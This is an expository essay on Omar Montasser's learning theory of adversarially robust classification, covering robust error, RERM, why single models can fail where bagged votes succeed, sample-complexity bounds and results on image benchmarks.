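# What Omar Montasser's learning theory implies for building reliably robust AI systems

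## Adversarial examples and the definition of robust learning

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters after a model's training so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool an image classifier called GoogLeNet. They raised or lowered every number in the photograph by .007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, choosing whichever direction increased the classifier's loss. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture, reports that the network's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, with no change that a person could see.

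Omar Montasser, an assistant professor in Yale's Department of Statistics and Data Science, works on the theory of this problem. His main co-authors are Nathan Srebro, who supervised his doctorate at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and Steve Hanneke, a learning theorist now at Purdue University. In his thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Montasser studies when and how one can use clean training data to learn a predictor that stays correct under attack. Attacks that corrupt the training data are a separate problem with its own literature.

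Attacks of this kind also work outside the laboratory, though less reliably than the panda example suggests. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports a large test of published attacks against commercial sign-reading systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of certain systems, but they did not transfer to the others, and overall success was much lower than academic results had led people to expect. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a related attack, in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made an autonomous car's vision system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Montasser's main results do not apply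 directly to that system, because they concern classifiers that choose between two labels and the system estimates distance.

### Robust error

The definition starts with a perturbation set U(x) for each input x, which contains every altered version of x that the adversary may use. For images, U(x) is usually the set of all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small amount. Montasser's general theorems hold for any nonempty U(x), so it could instead contain every slight rotation of the image, or every placement of a small sticker on it.

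Write y for the correct label of x and h for the model. The robust error of h is

R_U(h) = E[ max over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y} ]

where the average E runs over random pairs (x, y) from the population that the model will face, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the probability that a random input has at least one allowed alteration that the model misclassifies. If U(x) contains nothing but x itself, this is just the ordinary error.

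Suppose a model labels nine of ten inputs correctly, so its ordinary error is 10%. Suppose also that for four of those nine, some allowed alteration makes the model give the wrong label. If leaving an input unchanged counts as an allowed alteration, the original mistake is counted along with those four, and the robust error is 50%.

Real gaps between ordinary and robust error can be far larger. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of test images. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from blank to full ink, it erred on 99%. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An adversary who moves all n pixels by ε, each in the direction that its weight makes harmful, shifts the sum by ε × n × the average size of a weight. These images have 784 pixels, so at ε = .25 the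 shift is 196 times the average size of a weight, although no single pixel has moved very far. For a linear classifier, this is provably the worst alteration allowed, so 99% is its true robust error on those images. For a deep network, researchers usually can't find the worst alteration with certainty, so an attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the robust error.

The "max" in the formula matters because a model that copes with random noise can still fail against an adversary. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a neural network for handwritten digits. After training with random noise of the same size as the attack, the network still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as with no precaution. After training on adversarial examples, it misclassified 17.9%. Random noise is a poor substitute because its changes mostly cancel out in the sum, while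 an adversary's changes all push the same way.

The definition assumes that every alteration in U(x) keeps the label of x, so whoever chooses the set must be sure that no allowed change turns a real 3 into a real 7. It also assumes that inputs fall within the perturbation sets, since robust error does not measure mistakes on inputs outside all of them. Montasser and other co-authors handle such inputs by letting the model decline to answer.

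### RERM and adversarial training

The learner can't compute the robust error directly, because it is an average over a population that the learner knows only through a sample. The natural substitute is the robust error on the training data. Given a model class H, such as all neural networks of one architecture, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) chooses the model in H for which the fewest training inputs have at least one misclassified alteration. Without the adversary, RERM becomes empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest ordinary training error.

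Practitioners approximate RERM with adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a version with two nested steps. The inner step attacks the current network. It starts at a point in U(x) and repeatedly moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the result back into U(x) whenever it leaves. The outer step updates the network's parameters by ordinary gradient descent, using the altered inputs instead of the originals.

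This procedure falls short of RERM. It minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes, because a count has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The inner search may stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one, and the outer search isn't guaranteed to find the best network. Mądry and colleagues restarted the inner search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the peaks they found all had similar heights. This is decent evidence that attacks of the same type will not do much better, but, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out a rare, much worse alteration.

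Montasser's theory sets these difficulties aside. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats RERM as a black box that always returns an exact minimizer, and adversarial training as a heuristic for implementing it. A proof that RERM fails therefore applies even when the optimization is perfect. A positive theorem that uses RERM carries over to adversarial training only to the extent that adversarial training approximates RERM well.

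### What it means to learn

The standard framework for such questions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives m independent random examples and outputs a predictor. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor has error at most ε. Here ε is the tolerated error, and δ is the accepted chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The same m must suffice for every possible population of inputs, because the population is unknown. The sample complexity is the smallest m that suffices for a given ε and δ. Robust PAC learning has the same definition, with robust error in place of ordinary error.

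Robust learning is defined relative to a model class H, and the definition has two versions. In the realizable setting, some model in H has zero robust error, and the learner must get its own robust error down to ε. This assumption is strong because it requires a model in H that is right on every allowed alteration of essentially every input. A class can easily contain a model with no ordinary errors but no model with zero robust error. The agnostic setting drops the assumption and requires the learner to come within ε of the lowest robust error in H. If the best model in H has a robust error of 8% and ε is 2%, the learner has to reach 10%, so an agnostic guarantee can hold for a system that is still not very robust.

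The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class is, usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold on a line labels everything at or above a cut-off positive and everything below it negative. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but with two points, none can label the left one positive and the right one negative, so d = 1. Intervals, which label everything between two ends positive, can label two points in all four ways. They cannot label three points positive, negative, positive from left to right, so d = 2.

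The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of inputs and models. One fixes several models and checks whether every possible pattern of answers is produced by some input. With thresholds at 3 and 5, an input of 2 gets negative from both, an input of 4 gets positive from the first and negative from the second, and an input of 6 gets positive from both. No input gets negative from the first and positive from the second, so d* is also 1. In general d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10, and some classes reach that bound. Many familiar classes are far below it. For linear classifiers d and d* are of the same order, and for some neural networks, as Montasser notes, one is at most a polynomial in the other. d* matters when a learner combines several models, because it limits the patterns of agreement and disagreement that an adversary can exploit.

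Combining models also takes the learner outside the class. A proper learner, such as ERM or RERM, must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output something else, with H serving only as the standard of comparison. Suppose H is the class of intervals and a learner takes the majority vote of [0, 2], [1, 5] and [4, 6]. At least two of the three intervals cover the points from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5, but only [1, 5] covers the points between 2 and 4. The vote is therefore positive on two separate segments, which no single interval can represent.

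### The classical guarantee and uniform convergence

Without an adversary, none of this freedom is necessary, because a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and then ERM, a proper learner, is enough. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the number of examples required in the agnostic setting as (d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant factor. With d = 10, δ = 5% and ε = 5%, that is about 5,200 times the constant, and halving ε quadruples the number of examples. In the realizable setting, the number grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe ERM's sample complexity in the classical problem as essentially optimal.

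*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a chapter to the usual explanation, uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, training error is close to true error for all models in the class at once. A large sample gives a good estimate of the error of one model fixed in advance, but ERM picks its model after looking at the data, because that model fits them well. The guarantee therefore has to cover every model ERM might pick. If the class can reproduce any labels, it contains a model that fits the training set perfectly and is wrong everywhere else, and ERM may well choose it.

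Suppose instead that training error and true error differ by at most ε for every model in H. The chosen model's true error is then at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than the best model's, and the best model's training error is at most its own true error plus ε. So the chosen model's true error is at most 2ε above the best model's.

A finite VC dimension gives this uniformity because it limits how many ways the class can label a sample. Thresholds, for example, can label ten points in only 11 of the 1,024 possible ways. In general, a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most about (em/d)^d ways, where e ≈ 2.718, and for large m this is far fewer than 2^m. With so few possible labelings, it is unlikely that any classifier in the class has a much lower error on the sample than its true error.

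The argument for RERM was the same, with robust error in place of ordinary error. Every step of the 2ε argument still holds, provided that uniform convergence also holds for the robust error. That is controlled by the VC dimension of the robust losses, which depends on the patterns of "has a misclassified alteration" and "has none" that models in H can produce on a sample. If each input has at most k alterations, then m inputs have at most mk alterations in total, and H can label those in only a limited number of ways. Counting these labelings gives an upper bound on the VC dimension of order d log k.

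That bound is reassuring when k is small, but much less so for the perturbations people actually use. If each pixel value in a 784-pixel image can stay the same or move one step up or down, k is 3^784, so log k (to base 2) is about 1,243 and the bound on the sample size grows by roughly that factor. In the usual mathematical model, where pixels take any real value, k is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) observed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every earlier guarantee of robust learning they knew of relied on uniform convergence. They then proved that RERM can fail without uniform convergence, even when d = 1.

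## Why choosing one model can fail where a vote succeeds

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues built a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner, including RERM, can learn robustly, no matter how many examples it gets, even in the realizable setting. Their proof uses ordinary perturbation sets, balls of a fixed radius around each input.

The central lemma shows that for every sample size m, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner fails for some population. Some model in the class has zero robust error on that population, but with probability at least 1/7 over the m examples, the learner picks a model with robust error above 1/8.

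### Six inputs and fifteen models

The construction is small enough to check by hand when m = 2. It uses six inputs, all with the correct label positive, spaced far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. The class has 15 models, one for each pair of inputs. Each model wrongly predicts negative at exactly two points, one inside the perturbation set of each input in its pair, and predicts positive everywhere else. No two models share an error point. None of the error points is one of the six inputs, so all 15 models have zero ordinary error.

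The class has VC dimension 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require two different models that label the same point negative, and the class has no such pair.

Now suppose the data come from only four of the six inputs, each equally likely, and the learner doesn't know which four. The model whose errors lie near the other two inputs has zero robust error, so the setting is realizable. If the training sample contains only inputs 1 and 2, RERM discards the nine models with an error near either of them. The six remaining models all have zero robust training error, so the learner has no basis in the data for choosing among them.

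Suppose RERM picks the model with errors near inputs 3 and 4. The population's two unseen inputs could be any pair from 3, 4, 5 and 6. If they are 3 and 4, the robust error is 1/2. If they are 5 and 6, it is 0, and in the other four cases it is 1/4. The average over the six cases is 1/4, and no other choice from the class does better. A model with an error near a seen input does worse, averaging 3/8 or 1/2.

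The constants in the lemma follow from this average. If the learner's average robust error over all the possible populations is at least 1/4, then it is at least 1/4 for some population. Robust error never exceeds 1, so if it is above 1/8 with probability p, its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this bound to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. The argument for general m is the same, with 3m inputs, models that err near m of them, and populations on the other 2m.

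A majority vote of any three different models has robust error 0, whichever four inputs are involved, because at most one of the three is wrong at each point. The vote labels every point positive, which no single model in the class does.

Montasser and colleagues built one class for which every sample size is too small by putting a copy of the construction for each m in its own region of the input space. They made every model mislabel the inputs of all the other copies, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a model from another copy. More data can still help in any one of these problems. In the small case, only the right model is left once the learner has seen all four inputs. The PAC requirement fails because no single sample size is enough for every population.

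The same idea shows how badly uniform convergence can fail. With one model for every subset of m inputs, instead of one for every pair, the models produce all 2^m patterns of which inputs have a misclassified alteration. The VC dimension of the robust losses is therefore at least m, even though d is still 1.

### Few models are wrong at the same place

The vote succeeded because the models' errors never coincide. Montasser proved in August 2026 that something similar holds for every class of finite VC dimension in the realizable setting. Imagine running RERM on many independent samples S of n examples each, and write f_S for the resulting model. Then

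E over (x, y) [ max over z in U(x) of E over S [ 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ] ] is at most of order d/n,

up to a logarithmic factor that a sharper version of the argument removes. The inner average is the share of models that are wrong at the point z, so the adversary has to find one alteration that fools many models at once. The expected robust error of a single RERM model has the same ingredients with the maximum and the inner average swapped:

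E over (x, y) [ E over S [ max over z in U(x) of 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ] ].

Here the adversary picks a different z for each model, and by the 2019 theorem this quantity need not go to zero as n grows. Among the 15 models, a randomly chosen one is wrong somewhere near two of the six inputs on average, but at any given point at most one of the 15 is wrong.

The proof considers an adversary that follows a fixed rule φ, which assigns one alteration φ(x) to each input x without looking at the training sample. Predicting correctly on the points φ(x) is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. Every RERM model makes no mistakes on these points for its own training data, so ordinary PAC theory keeps its average error on new inputs at about d/n. This holds for every such φ, including the one that picks the alteration of each x that fools the largest share of RERM models. That φ depends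 on how the models behave collectively but not on any one sample. Someone attacking a single model chooses φ after seeing the model, so φ depends on the training sample and the argument no longer applies.

The average in the first formula also limits how often a majority vote can fail. If at least half the models are wrong on the same alteration of x, then x contributes at least 1/2 to that average. When the average is 1%, at most 2% of inputs can have such an alteration. On all other inputs, the majority vote is right on every alteration in the perturbation set.

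### From boosting to bagging

A real learner has only one sample and has to build all its models from it. The 2019 paper did this with boosting, which adds models to the vote one at a time and gives more weight to the points that earlier models got wrong.

The learner first runs RERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, proportional to d, and keeps the resulting models as a pool. There may be infinitely many alterations of the training inputs, so it keeps one representative for each pattern of right and wrong answers across the pool. The dual VC dimension ensures that the number of patterns is finite. For any weighting of these representatives, the ordinary PAC guarantee ensures that some model in the pool has a weighted error below 1/3. The learner adds that model to the vote, updates the weights and repeats until, for each representative, at least 5/9 of the chosen models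 are right. Finally, it reduces the vote to about d* models, which changes the share that are right on each representative by less than 1/18. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority is still right on every alteration of every training input.

This vote generalizes because a small part of the training data, on the order of d × d* examples, is enough to reconstruct it, and it is right on all the remaining examples, which act much like fresh test data. Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that the method might not be practical, and the number of RERM runs it requires is enough to make that likely.

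Montasser's 2026 algorithm replaces all this with bagging. Given n training examples and an accepted failure probability δ, it works as follows:

1. Choose the number of models, N, of order d* + log(1/δ).
2. For each model, pick a random whole number t from n/4 to n − 1 and keep only the first t training examples.
3. Draw t examples from these with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others drop out.
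4. Run RERM on this resample.
5. Output the majority vote of the N models.

Resamples can stand in for fresh samples because each one leaves some examples out. A resample of n − 1 draws with replacement from n examples misses any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. Every model trained on an example is right on all its alterations, so any wrong votes there come from models trained without it. At any alteration, the share of wrong votes among the models trained without the example is therefore at most e ≈ 2.7 times the share among all models, which is small for most examples by the frozen-adversary argument. The example acts as a new input for the models trained without it, so the bound carries over to the population.

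Choosing t at random turns a guarantee that holds on average into one that holds with probability 1 − δ. N depends on d* because the finite vote must be close, at every point at once, to the ideal vote over all possible resamples. If it were close only at typical points, the adversary would look for points where it was not.

Boosting is sequential because each round's weights depend on the earlier rounds, whereas the N runs of bagging can go in parallel. Boosting also has to handle the alterations itself, while bagging leaves them entirely to RERM. Unlike bagging, boosting forces the vote to fit every training example robustly. Bagging's resamples never include the last example, because t is at most n − 1. Montasser's algorithm for the agnostic setting uses RERM to find the largest part of the data that some model fits robustly, then boosts on that part with bagging as the base learner.

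Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same result for the realizable setting in September 2026, using a variant that keeps each training example with probability 1/2. Their proof is a counting argument. If a model is wrong near r of the training examples, RERM can return it only from subsets that omit all r, and at most one subset in 2^r does. A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of error patterns on the sample, so models with many errors can't make up much of the vote. Therefore, in a realizable sample of any size, at most 60d examples have an alteration that fools the vote trained on all the others. For d = 1, this is at most 1% of a sample of 6,000.

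### Does adversarial training need replacing?

Montasser and colleagues suggested in 2019 that people consider bagging and other ensemble methods as a departure from RERM. Adversarial training can still be used to train the members of a bagged vote, since each member comes from RERM, which adversarial training approximates. The theorem casts doubt on trusting a single such model because it fits the training data robustly. The proofs also don't support a vote of ordinarily trained networks, because they require each member to be right on every alteration of its own training inputs.

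The case against choosing a single model depends on the class of models, and the class that causes the failure is contrived. Its models err at isolated points, no two models share such a point, and the class omits the obvious solution, "always positive". Adding that function to the 15 models would mean a proper learner could succeed by choosing it. RERM might still fail, because the new function would only tie with the others that fit the training data. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network class of practical interest has such a gap between proper and improper learning. In experiments, adversarially trained networks often do much worse on new data than on training data, which is consistent with the theory but could have other causes.

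A vote of N networks is itself a single wider network, in which the N run side by side and a final unit takes the majority. The vote is therefore proper relative to the class of these wider networks, and the theorem gives no reason to avoid deploying a single large network. But I would not infer that training the wide network as a whole would work as well. The wider class contains every original model, as a vote of N identical copies, so RERM on that class could still return one of the bad ones. In the proofs, the vote's robustness comes from training its members on different subsets of the data, not from the size of the combined network.

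Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may be a form of overparameterization, which means giving a model more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. They cite *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024), which studies regressors that fit a linear function to random features of the input. It shows that the average of infinitely many such regressors, each already overparameterized, makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. If something similar were true of adversarially trained classifiers, one very wide network might replace the vote. That is a large assumption, because the result concerns regression with no adversary, and the members of the ensemble differ in their random features, whereas bagging varies the training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri say that no formal equivalence follows, and they leave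 it to experiments to test whether combining adversarially trained networks in this way improves robustness.

Proper learning can fail even under the weaker requirement of tolerant learning. There, the learner faces an adversary who can move an input by at most r, but it is compared with the best model in the class against a stronger adversary, who can move the input by up to (1 + γ)r. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) proves this by modifying the 2019 construction, on which proper learning would succeed with tolerance. In the modified version, each model errs at a sequence of points approaching an input, at distances r/p, r/p², r/p³ and so on, with a different prime p for each model. Because the primes differ, no two models err at the same point, and the VC dimension is still 1. Every ball around the input, however small, contains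 some of the errors, so weakening the adversary doesn't help.

The same paper also has a result more favorable to adversarial training. In the realizable setting, with tolerance, a single RERM run against the stronger adversary is enough if one then smooths the resulting model. The smoothed model labels each input with the majority of the original model's labels in a small ball around it. This method is still improper, but only slightly.

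Smoothing removes isolated errors because they take up no volume. If the smoothed model is wrong at a point, the original must be wrong on at least half of the ball around it, and that ball fills a definite share of the larger perturbation set. Checking finitely many points in each perturbation set is therefore enough to detect errors of that size, and with finitely many points uniform convergence holds again. But the share shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. For Euclidean balls in p dimensions, the sample-size bound has a term proportional to p × log(1 + 1/γ), where γ is the tolerance. With 784 pixels and a tolerance of 10%, this product is about 1,880. Montasser's bagging removes the term and needs no tolerance, but it takes many RERM runs instead of one.

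A class of models needs neither a vote nor smoothing if its projection number is finite. This number is the smallest k, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of models from the class, some single model in the class agrees with the collection's majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection dissent. For thresholds on a line, k is 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is the median threshold. For intervals (counting the empty one), k is 3. If two points each lie in more than two thirds of the intervals, more than a third of the intervals contain both points and therefore everything between them. A single interval can then cover every point that lies in more than two thirds of the intervals without covering any point that lies in less than a third of them.

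Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues used this condition for ordinary proper learning in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020). Hanneke and Shaeiri extended it to robust learning in the realizable setting. Their learner trains RERM models on subsets of the data as before, then outputs a single member of the class that agrees with the models' vote wherever few of them dissent. If that member is wrong at some alteration, at least a 1/k share of the RERM models must be wrong there too, which is rare. This learner needs a sample larger by a factor of roughly k log k.

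The bad class fails this condition. At every point, at least 14 of the 15 models are positive, so their majority vote is positive everywhere. No single model in the class is positive everywhere, so k is at least 15. The same construction has 84 models on nine inputs and 495 on twelve, and in the combined class no finite k works. For neural networks, the result helps only if the architecture's projection number is finite and reasonably small, and Hanneke and Shaeiri do not estimate that number for any architecture.

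## What robustness costs in data, training runs and knowledge of the attack

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's 2019 learner succeeds where RERM can fail, but its guarantee requires far more data than ordinary learning. In the realizable setting, their bound grows as d × d*/ε, up to logarithms, because reconstructing the learner's vote takes about d × d* training examples. The dual VC dimension d* can grow exponentially with d, and for d = 10, d × d* can reach 20,470.

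In 2026 this factor fell to d alone, which is 10 in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms. Montasser proved in August that bagging needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting. His agnostic bound also depends on d rather than d*, but it has some extra logarithms. A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri removed those and reached (d + log(1/δ))/ε². No learner can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning already needs this much data and is the special case in which the adversary can only leave inputs unchanged.

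### Why at most 60d examples fail

Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound of 60d comes from a short counting argument. Take a sample of m examples on which some model in the class makes no robust errors. Leave out each example in turn, run RERM on every subset of the others, and let all the resulting models vote. Suppose that q of the left-out examples have an alteration that the vote misclassifies, and fix one such alteration for each.

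Each of the 2^m subsets of the full sample gives a model, and any given example is missing from half of the subsets. For each of the q examples, at least half of the models from the subsets that omit it are wrong at its fixed alteration, which makes at least a quarter of all the models. The average model is therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q alterations. At least one model in 16 must be wrong at a fifth or more of them, because with fewer such models the average would be below a quarter, even if those models were wrong at every alteration.

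A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, if q is at least d. So some single pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from at least a 1/(16(eq/d)^d) share of the subsets. But these models are never wrong near their own training examples, so every subset behind that pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a 2^(−q/5) share of subsets does so. Both can hold only if

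2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only as a power of q. With d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. In general, q is at most 60d.

A new example from the population is in the same position as a left-out one, so the vote's expected robust error is at most 60d divided by the number of examples. With d = 10 and 60,000 examples, that is 1%. No computer could compute this vote, because 60,000 examples have 2^60,000 subsets, a number with about 18,000 digits. A vote over randomly selected subsets, on the order of d* of them, is a close enough approximation, but it makes the constant in the bound larger than 60.

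### What the data bounds do not promise

However much data an agnostic learner gets, its error guarantee never falls below the robust error of the best model in the class. The constants also matter. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so 60d/m exceeds 100% once the VC dimension d passes 833. Image networks have millions of weights, and VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as the number of weights. For such networks, the theorem describes how the amount of data needed scales but doesn't certify any particular model.

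But the bounds are for the worst possible perturbation set, and the problem can be much easier for a particular one. In an extreme case from the 2019 paper, the class contains every possible function, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary can turn any input into any other. The only sensible predictors then label every input positive or every input negative, and one example is enough to choose between them.

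Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro studied this dependence in 2022. As Montasser explains in the thesis, they found a learner with essentially the best possible sample complexity for each pairing of a class and a perturbation set. They also defined a complexity measure that determines when robust learning is possible for a given pairing. They conjectured that this measure is never much larger than the VC dimension, and Montasser proved this in 2026. Their conjecture that a different dimension exactly measures how much data each pairing needs is still open.

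Hanneke and Shaeiri summarize their result as showing that robustness has no additional "distribution-free statistical cost". This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 proof that robust learning needs extra data for certain populations. Each population consists of two round clouds of points in p dimensions, one for each label. According to Montasser and colleagues (2019), ordinary learning there needs only a constant number of examples, whatever p is, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √p/log p. Going from ten thousand dimensions to a million raises that lower bound nearly sevenfold.

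The two results are compatible because a distribution-free bound has to hold for the worst population. Linear classifiers, the natural choice for separating two such clouds, have VC dimension p + 1, so for some populations even ordinary learning needs on the order of p examples. Ordinary learning needs fewer examples for the clouds, and robustness raises that number, but not above the worst case for ordinary learning. A developer works with one population, which may well be an easy one, so robustness can increase the amount of data they need.

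### Training runs

The 2019 method calls RERM on the order of n^d times for n examples. With d = 10 and n = 60,000, n^d is about 6 × 10^47. Bagging needs only on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls, and Montasser proved that some classes require that order of calls. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For d = 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls to avoid this. More data doesn't help, since such classes exist for any sample size.

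The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why. Suppose a learner has made two calls, which returned models 1 and 2. The construction includes an input u that every model except model 1 labels positive, and an input v that every model except model 2 labels negative. The correct labels are positive for u and negative for v. But model 1 labels both inputs negative and model 2 labels both positive, so the learner can only guess which input is which. Any third model from the class would let the learner tell them apart, because two of the three models would then label u positive and two would label v negative.

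Montasser makes many copies of the inputs and shuffles each copy separately, so that the learner can't identify u and v in some other way. The learner then can't use training examples from some copies to learn anything about a new one. The class is also so large that many models fit the training data, and RERM is very unlikely to return the one with zero robust error.

Ordinary learning has no such requirement. Montasser cites recent work showing that a majority vote of just three ERM models is an optimal learner in that setting. However, the lower bound applies only to learners that access the class solely through RERM calls, so a learner that could exploit the structure of a network might need fewer calls. For linear classifiers, where d* is of the same order as d, bagging itself needs only about d calls.

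A single RERM run can also be enough if each input has at most k alterations, but the data bound then grows as d log k. The 2019 construction shows that a proper learner sometimes can't avoid a factor of log k. The table compares the three methods in the realizable setting for d = 10, leaving out constants and smaller logarithms. The single-run figure is for 784-pixel images in which each pixel can change by at most one step.

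| Method | Factor in the data bound | RERM runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single RERM model | 12,430 | 1 |
| Boosting (2019) | up to 20,470 | order of n^10 |
| Bagging (2026) | 10 | up to the order of 2,047 |

Bagging seems worthwhile for a developer with plenty of computing power and few labeled examples, provided that adversarial training comes close enough to RERM.

### When the learner does not know the attack

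All of these methods require knowledge of U(x), at least inside RERM. But the alterations people care about, such as "images that look the same to a person", are hard to write down. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies what a learner can do if it can only query an attack procedure. The learner submits a model and a labeled example. The procedure either confirms that the model is right on every allowed alteration or returns one that the model gets wrong.

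Their simplest algorithm submits each training example in turn, along with the current model, to an attack. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm gives the altered example and its correct label to an online learner, which updates its model after every mistake. The algorithm stops after a full pass in which no attack succeeds.

How long this takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best online learner. The opponent presents inputs one at a time and declares each prediction wrong, as long as some model in the class still fits all the answers. For thresholds on a line, this number is infinite even though d = 1. If the cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the opponent starts with the input 1/2. Whatever the learner predicts, half of the possible cut-offs fit the opposite answer, and the opponent can keep halving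 the remaining range forever. With only 1,024 possible cut-offs, the opponent can force ten mistakes.

In the realizable setting, the number of successful attacks on the algorithm is at most the Littlestone dimension. The number of examples it needs grows with that dimension, and the number of queries is at most the dimension times the number of examples. For a more elaborate algorithm in the same paper, the number of examples needed depends only on d and d*, but the number of queries is exponential in both. Montasser's 2026 theorem reduces the number of queries to a polynomial in d and d*, still multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

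Montasser and colleagues proved that a class is robustly learnable through such queries exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. For a finite set of thresholds, the number of queries must grow in proportion to this dimension, even if the learner knows the population of unaltered inputs perfectly. Thresholds on the whole line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they are easy to learn robustly when U is known but impossible when the learner can only query an attack.

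In software, every stored number has finite precision, so the Littlestone dimension is finite and the obstacle is how large it can be. A cut-off stored in 32 bits gives a dimension of at most 32. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 16 million for a network with a million 16-bit weights, which is too large to offer much reassurance.

Practical attack programs also miss some alterations that would work. For an imperfect attacker that doesn't change over time, the 2021 paper guarantees a low error against future attacks by that attacker, but the guarantee doesn't cover a different or improved one. Adversarial training also gets its information about U only through an attack program, and according to the paper, no formal guarantee was known for it even against the program used in training.

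### Results on image benchmarks

Experiments measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Montasser's thesis reports that the best results as of 2020 were about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, has a table of tested models. The highest CIFAR-10 figure in it is 73.71%, from a 2024 model that classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary network in the same table classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. The attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

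The table also contains some fairly clean comparisons showing that more data and larger networks both help. One network design reached 57.14% robust accuracy without extra training images and 65.87% with them. In another study, which used generated images, robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 64.20% when the network grew from 28 layers to 70 and became wider. A further increase to 106 layers raised it only to 64.58%.

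Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images, a loss that the sample-complexity bounds leave out. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On unaltered images, the robust models were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Their mean accuracy under attack was 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on ImageNet, where the attacks could change each pixel only half as much.

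All these figures depend on the attack used to measure them. Bunzel gives one 2024 model a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, while RobustBench lists the same model at 73.10%. RobustBench's figures can also come from attacks tailored to a model, which probably explains the difference.

A change outside the perturbation set can do much more damage. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to resist small pixel changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the fog result shows how badly a model can perform when its designers choose the wrong U.

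Longer training can also make a model less robust. In 2020 Rice and colleagues found that continued adversarial training can keep lowering the robust loss on the training data while performance under attack on new data gets worse, which they called robust overfitting. Their model reached 53.42% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting is consistent with the theory's result that RERM can fail on new data but, again, could have other causes.

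In 2022, Blum, Montasser, Shakhnarovich and Zhang proved that a learner whose models are robust on only a small share of inputs, say 10%, can be used to build a model that is robust on, say, 90%. On that small share, however, the initial models must withstand a larger perturbation set than the final model has to.

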